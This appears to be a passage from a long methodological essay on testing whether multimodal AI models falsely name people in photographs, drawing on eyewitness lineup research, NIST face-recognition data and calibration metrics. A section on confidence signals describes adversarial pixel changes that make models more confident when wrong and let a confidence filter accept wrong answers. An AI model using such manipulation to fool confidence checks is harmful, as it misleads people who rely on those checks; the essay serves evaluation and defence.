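The public figures have to be people the system can recognise, or the tester will mistake ignorance for caution. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters with questions about pictures of celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings. Depending on the model, 9% to 23% of the questions were about something it did not reliably recognise. They also cite a study of 16 models that handled Western subjects well and Asian and African ones poorly, so the public figures should come from many countries.

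Strangers should be people whose pictures have never been public, since a model may have learned a name for anyone who appears on the web. Volunteers who agree to the test are the obvious source. Using them also avoids the licence restrictions on the standard face datasets, which prevented Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel from testing any commercial models.

The strangers should match the public figures in age, sex and ethnicity. In NIST's data, pairs of people who differed in sex or region were perhaps 10 to 100 times less likely to produce a false match than pairs from the same group, so a random mix of strangers makes the test far too easy. The tester should also report results for each group separately. Qwen2-VL-7B, the best multimodal model in Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel's main comparison, got 77% right on pairs of White faces and 60% on pairs of African faces.

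A tester can find look-alikes by running a face search for someone who isn't in the gallery. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) did this with booking photographs of Black men, for an experiment on how witnesses respond to look-alikes. They used one photograph of each target to search a gallery and took the most similar picture of somebody else. They repeated this with galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 pictures, because the best match from a larger gallery is usually closer. A description of a test should therefore give the size of the gallery that supplied its look-alikes.

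One small flaw in their method is that they sampled each gallery separately, so the best match for a target among 5,000 pictures might be less similar than the best among 500. That couldn't happen if each larger gallery contained the smaller one. Testers also need to check that a look-alike is a different person. Grother reports that when supposedly different people get very high scores in a gallery of 12 million mugshots, the causes include one person enrolled under two identities, as well as twins and siblings. Twins and other multiples made up about 3% of US births in 2022, so they are too common to ignore.

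Synthetic faces have no true name, and testers can use them without anyone's consent. They can't replace photographs of real strangers, though, because a model may decline to name a synthetic face after detecting blurred edges or uneven skin tone. Testers would learn nothing from that about how it treats real photographs. Blends of two real people's faces need a separate category because they resemble both people.

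Vo and colleagues provide a useful procedure for degraded pictures. They took pictures that a model recognised and damaged them in steps, with increasing blur, noise, compression and loss of resolution. They tested the model after each step and kept the first version it failed to recognise, though some pictures remained recognisable at maximum damage. The procedure finds roughly where a careful system should stop giving a name, but artificial damage may not represent natural problems such as odd angles and partly hidden faces.

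A tester should damage the pictures of strangers too, because poor images can cause false matches as well as misses. Grother shows a picture of 32 by 24 pixels that received a high score against a different person's face. In his data, both misses and false matches became more common as the head turned away from the camera.

Masking the face, or editing the person out of the photograph, tests whether the name came from the face. Vo and colleagues replaced the whole picture with a white canvas and dropped any question that at least one of the four models still answered correctly. This step and a filter that excluded yes-or-no and either-or questions together removed 23% of their questions about popular subjects and 52% of those about plants and animals.

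### What makes fillers fair

The white canvas has a close equivalent in police work. In a fair lineup, people who know only the witness's description of the culprit can't tell which face is the suspect's. Wixted and Mickes report that 48 people given the descriptions from the Houston cases picked the suspect no more often than chance. Both checks remove the evidence that is supposed to matter and test whether the right answer can still be found without it.

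If the fillers are too unlike the culprit, an innocent suspect who happens to resemble him will stand out. Wixted and Mickes simulated such lineups, giving the fillers an average match signal of 0, the innocent suspect 1 and the culprit 2.5, and setting the threshold for high confidence at 2.77. An innocent suspect's signal then exceeds the threshold about 3.8% of the time and a filler's about 0.3%. If half the suspects are guilty, about 91% of high-confidence identifications of the suspect will be correct, compared with 99% if the innocent suspect were no more similar to the culprit than a filler.

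They then looked for this bias in the Houston data by letting the model estimate the innocent suspects' average signal. The estimate was no higher than the fillers' average, which suggests the Houston lineups didn't have this bias, but the result rests on only 348 lineups and on the model's other assumptions.

Argueta and colleagues built lineups that were biased by design. Their look-alike was the closest match in its gallery, while the fillers ranked 21st to 25th in the gallery of 5,000. Even the smallest gallery, with 500 pictures, tended to supply a look-alike closer to the target than any filler, because its closest match would on average rank about tenth among 5,000. This realistically models what happens when police put a search result into an ordinary lineup, but for a fair test of recognition, the tester should choose the look-alike and the fillers by the same rule.

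Fillers can also be too similar to the suspect. Argueta and colleagues cite research by Bergold and Heaton on choosing fillers from large databases, which can produce fillers so similar to the suspect that witnesses pick them more often. In signal detection terms, the culprit's and fillers' signals move closer together, so *d′* falls even though the witness's memory is unchanged. In a lineup of identical twins, a correct pick would be mostly luck. Police forces often avoid this problem by matching fillers to the witness's description, as Houston did. The fillers then share the features the witness mentioned but can differ in others, which a witness with a good memory can use to tell the culprit from the fillers.

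### Three ways to ask

Asking "Who is this?" measures false naming most directly, because it is the question users ask, but the answers are the hardest to score. Vo and colleagues tried open questions in early experiments and dropped them because the answers were difficult to evaluate. A model asked about a person might give a first name or a character's name, or say the person "looks like" an actor. The tester needs a written rule for such answers before the test begins. A sensible rule is to count any specific name, however tentative, as naming and to record the hedge separately.

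An open question can also imply that a name exists. In a later experiment, Vo and colleagues had a model identify the subject of a photograph by asking what the entity was and telling the model to mention the entity's proper name. That works for a set of famous subjects, but with a stranger it is like asking a witness which of six men committed the crime without warning that the culprit may not be among them.

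The question "Is this X?" is easy to score, but it is a showup, and a model may say yes only because it tends to agree. In the test described earlier, Grok-4 accepted most of the false face pairs as well as the true ones. It would have scored very well if the test had included only true pairs.

Vo and colleagues asked four questions about each picture. One contained the true name, and each of the other three contained a distractor, a name chosen at random from the same type, such as another mammal for a mammal. They counted the subject as recognised only if the model answered yes to the true name and no to all three distractors. The distractors serve as fillers, because a yes to any of them is a known error.

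It is easy to work out how well guessing does. If a model answers yes with probability *p* each time, whatever the picture shows, it passes with probability

*p*(1 − *p*)³.

This probability is 0 for a model that always answers yes or always answers no, and it peaks at 10.5% when *p* is one quarter. Grok-4 accepted 91% of true face pairs and rejected 26% of false ones. A model with those rates whose answers were independent would pass only 1.6% of the time (0.91 × 0.26³).

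These figures assume that the distractors are plausible. If the picture shows an elderly man and two of the three distractors are young women, a model can reject those two without recognising anybody, and the best a guesser can do rises to 25%. In tests with pictures of people, the distractors should match the person shown in sex, approximate age, ethnicity and occupation, and should be about as famous.

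The protocol also differs from a real lineup in that the model answers each question separately and can accept several names. Vo and colleagues give the same label, "unknown entity", to a model that rejects the true name and to one that accepts all four names. The first has failed to identify someone, while the second would give a face a wrong name if asked. A tester interested in false naming should therefore keep the individual answers.

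In the published protocol, one of the four names is always right, so every trial is target-present. A target-absent version would show a stranger and ask about four public figures, and the correct answer to all four questions would be no. If the stranger is a look-alike, one of the four names should be the public figure they resemble. A model that always answers no would pass every target-absent trial and fail every target-present one, so the test needs both kinds.

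The four-question protocol can establish which public figures a model can recognize, and the open question can then measure how often it names a stranger unprompted. A model may accept the right name when offered it but be unable to produce it, so a score on one test is a poor substitute for a score on the other.

### How the base rate changes what a name is worth

Suppose that a share *b* of the pictures show someone whom the system could correctly name. Let *t* be the rate of correct choices on those target-present trials, and *a* the rate of false choices on target-absent ones. Out of all trials, a share *bt* produces a correct choice and a share (1 − *b*)*a* produces a false one. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a choice is correct:

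*bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*a*).

In the viewing-distance experiment, witnesses who saw all the faces together chose the suspect with high confidence in 29.8% of target-present lineups and an estimated 0.63% of target-absent ones. The third column of the table uses the same witnesses but counts every filler they confidently picked as a false naming. The false-naming rate is then 3.8% in target-absent lineups and 1.2% in target-present ones.

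| Share of trials that are target-present | Correct, suspect choices only | Correct, all choices counted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 86% |
| 35% | 96% | 78% |
| 5% | 71% | 29% |
| 1% | 32% | 7% |

The witnesses' memories and confidence are identical in every row. At a base rate of 1%, 100 of 10,000 lineups would include the culprit, and witnesses would confidently choose the culprit in about 30 of those. In the other 9,900, they would confidently choose about 62 innocent suspects.

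A shortcut is to divide *t* by *a*, which gives about 47 here, and multiply the pre-lineup odds that the suspect is guilty by the result. At a base rate of 1%, odds of 1 to 99 become 47 to 99, a 32% probability of guilt. To keep confident suspect choices 95% accurate, the police would need the right person in at least 29% of their lineups.

The 35% row is the estimate for Houston. Wixted and Mickes checked the method behind it by pooling laboratory data and ignoring which lineups contained the culprit. The model estimated that the culprit was in 45% and 60% of lineups in the two formats, and the true shares were 50% and 61%. That supports the method, at least for fair lineups, but Wixted and Mickes know of no comparable estimate for any other police force. The share of nameable people in the pictures users give a chatbot will differ from the Houston figure and vary with the use.

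An overall accuracy score hides all this because it depends on the mix of trials the tester chose. Testers should report the two rates separately so that readers can put them into the formula with their own base rate. Measuring the rate of false naming usually takes more trials. If a system names nobody in 300 pictures of strangers, its true rate of false naming could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000 pictures without an error.

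### How gallery size multiplies false matches

For a system that searches a gallery, the false-choice rate *a* depends on how many people are in it. Let *f* be the probability that one comparison between different people exceeds the threshold. A search for someone who isn't enrolled avoids a false match only if all *N* comparisons stay below it, which has probability (1 − *f*)^*N* if they are independent. The chance of at least one false match is therefore

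1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

When *N* × *f* is much smaller than 1, this is close to *N* × *f*, so ten times as many people means about ten times as many false matches. NIST gives the example of a casino that keeps photographs of 500 known cheats and uses a threshold with a false match rate of one in a million. Each innocent visitor then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false match, and 10,000 visitors a day produce about five false alarms. If the system also catches one real cheat that day, only about one alarm in six is right.

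With the same threshold and a gallery of 100,000, the chance of a false match rises to 9.5% per search. With 12 million people, a false match is practically certain. To keep the chance at 1 in 1,000 in a gallery that large, *f* would have to be about 1 in 12 billion.

The formula can fail in several ways. First, *f* differs between groups. In another of NIST's examples, a gallery holds 20,000 women, who falsely match each other at a rate of 1 in 100,000, and 80,000 men, who do so at a rate of 1 in 10 million. Men and women never match each other. A search for a woman who isn't enrolled then has about an 18% chance of a false match, and a search for a man has less than 1%, even though the gallery holds fewer women. A single average value of *f* would hide this difference.

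Comparisons within one search are also not independent. If a search image falsely matches one photograph of a person, it is more likely to falsely match other photographs of that person or of their siblings. A very poor search image may score highly against many gallery entries, which would concentrate false matches in a few searches.

Some software does not make *N* separate comparisons. It may adjust each score according to the other scores in the gallery, or index the gallery so that it can search without checking every entry. For some of these algorithms, NIST finds that the false-positive rate stays roughly constant as the gallery grows. Testers should measure the rate at the gallery size the operator will use, because a rate calculated from pairs of faces may be badly wrong.

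### NIST's one-to-many results

NIST's published comparison of demographic groups uses a gallery of about 350,000 people photographed at border crossings. The searches use good-quality portraits like those in visa applications. For each algorithm, NIST sets the threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women who aren't in the gallery return somebody. It then applies that threshold to everyone.

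One example algorithm returned a wrong person for 1 in 16 East Asian women and about 1 in 1,300 East European men. Part of this 80-fold gap comes from the gallery, which holds 94,115 East Asian women and only 17,188 East European men. Dividing each rate by the number of people in the group, an approximation NIST itself uses, gives about 1 in 1.5 million per comparison for the women and 1 in 22 million for the men. The algorithm itself therefore accounts for a roughly 15-fold difference, and the make-up of the gallery accounts for the rest.

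Algorithms vary widely. One had a false-positive rate of roughly 40% for East Asian women, about 200 times its rate for East European women. Another kept every group's rate within three times that of East European women. NIST warns that these rates apply only to this gallery, and recommends setting the threshold for whichever group has the highest false-positive rate. The photographs were clear, so an operator can't expect better cameras alone to remove the problem.

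The miss rate means little without the corresponding false-positive rate. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (July 2024) reported that the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of people at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. The article's conclusion that the software correctly identified individuals 99.85% of the time holds only for people in the gallery. If 1 in 1,000 of the people searched were enrolled, as might happen with a stadium watchlist, about half of the matches would be wrong.

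Police have often searched with no threshold, so the software returns a fixed number of candidates for a person to review, and its false-positive rate is 100%. A threshold doesn't always prevent false leads. Grother describes a search with Clearview AI, a commercial face search service, in which a threshold of 45 returns nobody. The operator can then lower it to 42, which produces two leads. A realistic test has to include that second step, because the first result, nobody, may have been the right answer.

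The formula does not apply to a multimodal model, which has no gallery to count and no fixed threshold. Testers have to measure its rate of false naming by showing it strangers and look-alikes and recording how often it gives a name.

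## Measuring what a model's confidence is worth

Trials with strangers and look-alikes show how often a model gives a wrong name. If the tester also records the model's confidence with each name, the same trials show whether it is more confident in right names than in wrong ones. The results can be plotted as a confidence-accuracy curve like the one for witnesses, except that every wrong name counts as an error.

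### Choosing and recording a signal

A tester can estimate a multimodal model's confidence by asking it for a numerical confidence rating, reading the probability it assigned to the words of its answer, or asking the same question many times and counting how often it gives the same name. With an open model, researchers can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the network's internal activity whether an answer is right.

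In *The Role of Model Confidence on Bias Effects in Measured Uncertainties*, Liu, Wang and He (2025) compared some of these signals in GPT-4o. Each question showed a picture with two true and two false descriptions, and the model had to pick a true one. They scored each signal by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

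| Confidence signal | AUROC, VL-CheckList questions | AUROC, CREPE questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability from one prompt | 0.735 | 0.580 |
| Average over ten repeats of the same prompt | 0.723 | 0.602 |
| Average over ten reworded prompts | 0.776 | 0.651 |

Rewording helped on both sets, while plain repetition helped on only one. Liu and colleagues also found that the quirks of a single prompt inflated confidence most when the model's underlying confidence was low. If the same is true of faces, a single prompt will exaggerate confidence most for strangers, whom a model should be least confident about naming. Their questions were about general images, so a tester would have to check this with faces.

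The model should give its confidence in the same reply as the name, just as police should ask a witness about confidence straight away. A follow-up such as "Are you sure?" may change the model's answer as well as measure its confidence. It is also better to ask for confidence before any explanation. *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship* reports that, in people, describing a face can change how well confidence tracks accuracy. Some models reason at length before they answer. The tester can't reverse that order, but can save the reasoning and analyse it separately.

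### Scoring the names

Each reply is a right name, a wrong name or an abstention, and a tentative name still counts as a name. The tester groups the names by confidence and calculates the share that are right in each group. Testers often use ten equal bands from 0% to 100%, but if a model only gives confidences of 80%, 90% and 95%, each of those values should have its own group. Results from small groups should be reported with an interval. If 47 of 50 names in a group are right, the estimate is 94%, but the true figure could plausibly be between 84% and 98%.

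The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, and larger groups count for more:

ECE = Σ (*nₖ* / *N*) × |accuracy*ₖ* − confidence*ₖ*|,

where *nₖ* is the number of names in group *k* and *N* is the total. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0.

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence in a name and *y* is 1 if the name is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Suppose a name has a true probability *p* of being right. The expected score is then

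*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term on the right is zero only when *c* equals *p*, so a model can't improve its expected score by overstating or understating its confidence. The second term is small only when *p* is close to 0 or 1. A model that is right half the time and always gives 50% confidence has an ECE of 0, but its Brier score is 0.25 and its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which names to believe.

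ECE and the Brier score are both averages, so a small group of disastrous answers can have little effect on them. The figures in this table are invented.

| Stated confidence | Names given | Right names | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 99 | 33% | 3 points |
| 60% | 400 | 248 | 62% | 2 points |
| 80% | 250 | 205 | 82% | 2 points |
| 99% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 39 points |

This model's average confidence is 58%, and 58% of its names are right. Its ECE of 0.04 would be excellent for a published result. Yet 20 of the 50 names it gave with 99% confidence are wrong, and those are the names a user is most likely to act on. The Brier score also barely reflects this overconfidence. If the model had given those 50 names with 60% confidence, its score would have improved only from 0.218 to 0.210.

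### Coverage, error and abstentions

Coverage is the share of pictures for which the system gives a name. An operator can usually reduce the share of names that are wrong by withholding those below some level of confidence, but this also lowers coverage. Suppose the 1,000 invented names came from a test with 2,000 pictures. Accepting all of them gives 50% coverage, and 42% of the names are wrong. Accepting only those with at least 80% confidence reduces coverage to 15% and the error rate to 22%. Raising the threshold to 99% reduces coverage to 2.5%, but the error rate rises to 40%. A tester can see this increase by plotting the error rate against coverage.

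The other 1,000 pictures, where the system gave no name, need to be counted separately. Suppose that half of the 2,000 pictures showed strangers, and that the system abstained on 700 strangers and 300 people it could have named. Adding the 700 correct abstentions to the 582 right names gives an overall accuracy of 64%, even though the system gave 300 strangers, or 30% of them, somebody else's name. A system that never named anyone would score 50% on the same test without misidentifying anyone.

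A model sometimes abstains because a rule forbids naming people, whether or not it recognised the person. The tester should count these abstentions separately where possible, because they don't measure how well the model judges its own knowledge. Confidence in "I don't know who this is" should also be plotted on its own curve. Witnesses' confidence is usually less informative when they reject a lineup than when they choose someone from it, and a tester shouldn't assume that models are any better.

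### Training models to state their confidence

Much of the recent evidence on multimodal models' confidence comes from general visual questions, such as reading a diagram or solving a geometry problem. It shows ways confidence can fail, but the numbers may not be the same for faces.

A wrong answer to a visual question can come from misreading the picture or from faulty reasoning about it. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) therefore trains models to describe the picture, reason about it and give a separate confidence for each step. It combines the two numbers using the harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower one than an ordinary average is. If a model is 30% confident in what it saw and 90% confident in its reasoning, the combined confidence is 45%, compared with 60% for an ordinary average.

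Training rewards the model for a right answer and subtracts a penalty based on the squared gap between its combined confidence and the outcome, as in the Brier score. The researchers had no labels for whether each description of a picture was right, so they instead blanked out 80% of the picture and measured how much the model's word probabilities changed. A large change suggests that the description depends on the picture. They combined the size of the change with a measure of how concentrated the probabilities were, and rewarded the model when its visual confidence agreed with the result.

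The training used 12,000 questions. The table gives averages over 13 test sets for two sizes of the open model Qwen3-VL.

| Model | Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 4B | Original | 52% | 0.52 | 0.421 |
| | Best rival method | 70% | 0.69 | 0.167 |
| | VL-Calibration | 73% | 0.76 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8B | Original | 61% | 0.55 | 0.401 |
| | Best rival method | 73% | 0.67 | 0.171 |
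| | VL-Calibration | 76% | 0.76 | 0.071 |

The comparison with the best rival is safer than the one with the original models. Part of the improvement over the original models comes from better answers, since an overconfident model becomes better calibrated just by being right more often. Some of the original models' figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. On Geo3K, a set of geometry problems, the smaller model was right 51% of the time and its confidence ranked answers no better than chance. Its ECE should then have been about 0.5 at most, but Xiao and colleagues report 0.773.

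Splitting the confidence in two by itself lowered the smaller model's ECE only from 0.167 to 0.164. Rewarding visual confidence lowered it to 0.121, and heavier penalties for words with little support in the picture produced the rest of the reduction.

Results on the CLEVR test set show why ECE should be reported with AUROC. The original 4B model was right 92% of the time and had an ECE of only 0.025, but its AUROC was 0.52. It was well calibrated because it was nearly always right and nearly always confident, but its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. After training, its ECE was slightly worse, at 0.035, but its AUROC was 0.80, which makes the trained model much better for deciding which answers to trust.

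The benefits were also uneven. On MMMU-Pro, a hard test covering many academic subjects, the trained 4B model still had an ECE of 0.335, hardly better than the best rival's 0.340. If calibration varies this much between kinds of visual question, a good result on diagrams gives little reason to trust a model's confidence about faces.

One of Xiao and colleagues' checks would transfer easily to naming people. They removed the picture from mathematics questions that depend on it. The original 4B model's average confidence fell only from 93% to 70%, while the best rival's fell from 94% to 53% and VL-Calibration's from 83% to 22%. The equivalent for naming is to mask the face and compare the model's confidence before and after. If the confidence hardly changes, it can't be coming mainly from the face.

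### Does confidence depend on the reasoning?

When a model writes out its reasoning before giving a confidence percentage, it seems to base the percentage on that reasoning. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the original Qwen3-VL models and in the versions with VL-Calibration training.

The researchers replaced one part of a response (the description of the picture, the reasoning or the answer) with a substantially different version, then measured how far the model's probabilities for each confidence score from 0 to 10 shifted. The table shows how often the shift was negligible, meaning no more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, in the 4B models on four sets of mathematics questions.

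| Part replaced | Original model | After VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the picture | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

Calibration training had made the stated confidence less sensitive to everything the model had written, including the answer it was supposed to be about.

Next, the researchers hid some or all of the models' own reasoning from them when the models stated their confidence. Confidence fell slightly as more of the reasoning was hidden, then rose again when all of it was. Across ten test sets, hiding all of the reasoning lowered the original 4B model's confidence by about 4 points out of 100 and raised the trained model's by about 1.

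They also looked at places where a model wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck", which appeared in 23% of the original model's responses and 57% of the trained model's. If confidence reflected the doubt in these phrases, it should have fallen after them, but it did not systematically fall in either model. In the original model, confidence changed by no more than 2 points after 79% of the phrases. In one example, the model wrote six such phrases, gave a wrong answer and rated its confidence at 9 out of 10.

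Despite these results, the trained 4B model's confidence does carry information about accuracy. Its AUROC on these test sets was 0.76, compared with 0.54 for the original model. That information presumably comes more from the question and the picture than from the written reasoning. Yang and colleagues point out that a model could get a low ECE by learning how often it is right on easy and hard kinds of questions, without checking the particular answer.

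A model might learn that it is usually right about people on red carpets and then be very confident when it misnames a look-alike there. This overconfidence would be dangerous, but the average curve of accuracy against confidence could still look fine, so the tester should draw separate curves for look-alikes, strangers and well-known people.

The experiments tested fairly small models, mostly on mathematics. InternVL3.5-8B, a model from another family, gave similar results, but it contains a Qwen language model, so those results aren't fully independent evidence.

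### The same answer with different confidence

A witness's choice and confidence come from the same match signal in the signal detection account. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, show how much the two can diverge in multimodal models. They tested four open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on three sets of general visual questions. For each model and question set, they used 1,000 items, half of them with right answers.

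The researchers tested seven confidence signals, including answer probabilities and probes. On unaltered images, the signals were reasonably informative, with a median AUROC between 0.72 and 0.83. The researchers then made small, deliberate changes to the pixels that left the model's answer identical, character for character. In 83 of the 84 combinations of signal, model and question set, they could push the AUROC below 0.5, which means the models tended to be more confident when they were wrong than when they were right.

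For these 83 results, the attacker knew which answers were right. For two of the signals, the researchers also tried an attacker who didn't know, and the AUROC still fell to between 0.26 and 0.46. They also tested a filter that let through 10% of wrong answers on unaltered pictures. Under attack, it accepted up to 85% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. Checking the answers with a separate model helped only while the attacker had no access to that model.

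Ordinary photographs haven't been altered to mislead a model, so the figures for untouched pictures are the better guide to everyday use. But many naming systems accept pictures from anyone, and some uploaders may want the system to accept a false name. A confidence filter that does well on an ordinary test offers little protection against those uploaders. The main results also leave out the confidence percentages that models write in their answers, which are what most users see.

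### Evidence from faces

The face-matching tests by Estrada-Real and colleagues are closer to the task of naming people. The three multimodal models' scores separated same-person pairs from different-person pairs well, but the scores weren't on a common scale. The threshold at which false matches and missed matches occurred at equal rates differed between models, so a score of 0.7 pointed towards the same person if it came from Gemma but towards different people if it came from Qwen or Ovis.

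A model that names someone from a single picture also has to recall what that person looks like and connect that appearance with the right name. Its confidence could be unreliable at any of those steps, so it needs to be tested on naming people.

### What a witness's reasons add

Witnesses often explain their choices, and the explanation can help predict accuracy even when their confidence is already known. Ayala, Smith and Wells (2025), in *Beyond the confidence-accuracy relation*, examined confidence, decision time and the words witnesses used to justify their decisions. Each helped predict accuracy independently of the other two, both when witnesses chose someone and when they chose no one, and the best predictions used all three.

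The researchers had trained a classifier to tell accurate from inaccurate witnesses by their language. It appeared to have found a distinction that psychologists already knew. Accurate witnesses tended to use absolute language, as in "That's him", while inaccurate ones tended to compare the faces, as in "He looks the most like him". Comparative language fits a witness who picks the closest match among six faces without recognising any of them.

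Accuracy can vary greatly with decision time, even among very confident witnesses. In *Distinguishing Between Reliable and Unreliable Eyewitnesses*, Dodson (2020) describes an experiment from his laboratory in which the most confident people were right almost 95% of the time if they chose within a few seconds. At around ten seconds their accuracy was about 75%, and for still slower choices it approached 50%. In an earlier experiment by Sauerland and Sporer, a stranger asked people for directions, and they later tried to pick him out of a lineup. Those who chose within six seconds were right 72% of the time, while those who took longer were right 36% of the time. Fast, highly confident choices were right more than 96% of the time. Speed is less useful in a showup, where Carlson and colleagues found a much smaller difference in decision time between correct and false identifications.

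Seale-Carlisle, Grabman and Dodson (2022), in *The language of accurate and inaccurate eyewitnesses*, found that adding witnesses' verbal statements of confidence to their numerical ratings improved predictions of accuracy. Grabman, in *Understanding Verbal Confidence Statements*, reports that a witness's wording separates right from wrong identifications better when the witness is good at recognising faces.

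Listeners don't always interpret reasons correctly. In *Does Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistance Mitigate Biased Evaluations of Eyewitness Identifications?*, Kelso, Grabman and colleagues (2024) asked 1,010 people to judge identifications by highly confident witnesses. Participants without AI help thought a witness who gave a specific reason, such as "I remember his eyes", was less likely to be right than one who said "I remember him", even though the identifications were correct. An AI system's estimate of the witness's accuracy removed this bias, but only in participants who considered the AI very useful.

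The people who run lineups may be no better at judging which decisions are reliable. *The confidence-accuracy relationship for lineup decisions holds for the Dutch identification procedure* reviews three small experiments. In two, the decisions that administrators judged reliable were more often accurate. In the third, there was no significant relationship between their judgments and accuracy.

*Assessing Verbal Eyewitness Confidence Statements Using Natural Language Processing* describes a program that sorted the statements of 4,541 adult witnesses into high, medium and low confidence and was correct 71% of the time. A tester could use a similar program to classify an assistant's tone as sure, fairly sure or doubtful, then plot how often the names it gives are right at each level.

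### What a model's reasons add

Writing an explanation might help a model find the right name, and reading it might help a person judge whether the name is right. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for the first effect.

Researchers studied four open models, with 9 to 30 billion parameters, that reason at length before answering. On questions that required knowledge about the subject of a picture, 76.3% of the models' errors came from mistaking the subject for something else. When the researchers supplied the name, the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly. The models mostly had the knowledge but had failed to recognise the subject.

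For the main experiment, Min and colleagues selected pictures whose subject a model had recognised in some but not all of eight attempts. They found the first wrong name in the reasoning from a failed attempt. Just before or after that name, they inserted either a distinctive visual clue or a general description of the picture, then let the model continue. For a painting of Saints Peter and Paul, the clue was a pair of keys beside one of the men, because keys are a traditional attribute of Saint Peter. A general description would mention two bearded men in reddish robes. The table shows the change in correct answers compared with inserting nothing.

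| Inserted text | Before the first wrong name | After the first wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctive clue | +13.3 points | +7.2 points |
| General description | +2.1 points | −0.7 points |

Adding more description therefore did little, but the right detail helped even after the model had proposed a wrong name. These clues were very good, however, because another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, had produced them with the correct answer available, and the researchers kept only those that let a further model guess the subject without seeing the picture. A model working alone has to find the clue first, and in one of the tests only 30.4% of the pictures had a clue that met the researchers' standard.

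It is less clear whether a clue in the model's reasoning is a sign that the name is right. Min and colleagues trained models to look for clues, which raised recognition by about 2 points on average. A rival training method, which rewarded accurate descriptions in general, also led the smaller model to mention clues more often than plain training on right answers did (60.3% versus 56.7%), but the model was right slightly less often on pictures that contained a clue (26.5% versus 27.1%). A model can mention a clue without using it, and it can also invent one.

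Confident wording doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. One test picture showed the Dead Sea from above. Before the training, a model called the lake's shape "iconic" and identified it as the Sea of Galilee, using the absolute language that tends to accompany accuracy in witnesses. After the training, it noticed the evaporation ponds at the southern end and gave the right answer. This is a single example, but it is a reason to test whether the pattern holds in models before relying on it.

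Yang and colleagues' results suggest that a model's reasons should be scored separately from its stated confidence, which may barely reflect them. Someone who doesn't know the right answers could mark each explanation for specific visual details, comparisons between candidates and expressions of doubt. The tester can then check whether these marks predict accuracy on new pictures better than the stated confidence alone. The tester can also include the length of the reasoning as a rough counterpart to a witness's decision time, rather than the model's reply time, which also depends on how busy the servers are.

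The experiment with inserted clues covered many kinds of subject, and the results may be different for people. A landmark's distinctive feature usually belongs to that landmark alone, but the most distinctive detail in a photograph of a person may be a shirt number, a uniform or a stage, which could also appear in a picture of somebody else. The tester should also record whether the detail is part of the face, and include photographs of strangers who share the clothing or setting of someone famous.

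## How later information changes a witness's identification and confidence

The high accuracy of confident witnesses applies to a first test under pristine conditions, before anyone has reacted to the witness's choice. Afterwards, a detective may tell the witness that they chose well, another witness may describe someone different, or the suspect's photograph may appear in the news. Contamination is a change in an identification, or in the witness's confidence in it, caused by such information rather than by the person's appearance. Much of the early research concerned memories of events, where experimenters know exactly what a person saw.

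### Misinformation and source monitoring

In the 1970s the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus began asking people misleading questions about things they had just watched. She and John Palmer showed people a film of a car accident and asked how fast the cars were going. The estimates depended on whether the question said the cars had "hit" or "contacted" each other. But people are poor at judging speed, so the wording may have influenced their guesses without changing their memories.

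Her later results were harder to explain that way. In an experiment that The American Prospect describes, students watched a film of an accident, and Loftus asked half of them how fast a white sports car was going when it passed the barn. The film had no barn, but about 20% later said they had seen one. In 1978 Loftus, Miller and Burns showed people slides of a car at a road sign, asked them a question that mentioned a sign, and then asked which of two slides they had seen. About 75% were right if the question had named the correct sign, and 41% if it had named the wrong one. Psychologists call this loss of accuracy the misinformation effect.

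Loftus thought that the new detail could alter the memory. McCloskey and Zaragoza objected in 1985 that the same result could occur with no change in memory. Some people may never have noticed the sign and would have guessed without the suggestion, while others may have remembered both signs but trusted the questioner. To test this, McCloskey and Zaragoza left the suggested detail out of the final choice. People who had seen a hammer and then read about a screwdriver had to choose between a hammer and a wrench. If the suggestion had erased the hammer from memory, they should have done worse than people who had not been misled, but the two groups did about equally well.

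Other researchers turned to source monitoring, the process by which people decide whether a remembered detail came from, for example, the event, a later conversation or imagination. They infer the source from clues such as how vivid the detail is. Lindsay and Johnson found in 1989 that the misinformation effect disappeared when they asked people for the source of each detail instead of asking only whether it had been in the picture. In 1990 Lindsay warned people before the test that the suggested details were wrong. Many still reported seeing them if the suggestion had come soon after the event and in similar circumstances, so they weren't simply trusting the questioner. He also found some loss of memory for the original details, so confusion about sources can't be the whole explanation. Careful questioning may therefore help witnesses identify where a detail came from, but it can't restore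 lost memories.

### Feedback after an identification

In 1998 Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield studied what happens when someone praises a witness's choice. Their participants watched a security video of a gunman and tried to pick him out from photographs. He wasn't in any of them, so all 352 identifications were wrong. The researchers told some participants, "Good, you identified the actual suspect." They told others that the suspect was someone else and gave the rest no feedback. Then they asked everyone how certain they had been when they made their choice.

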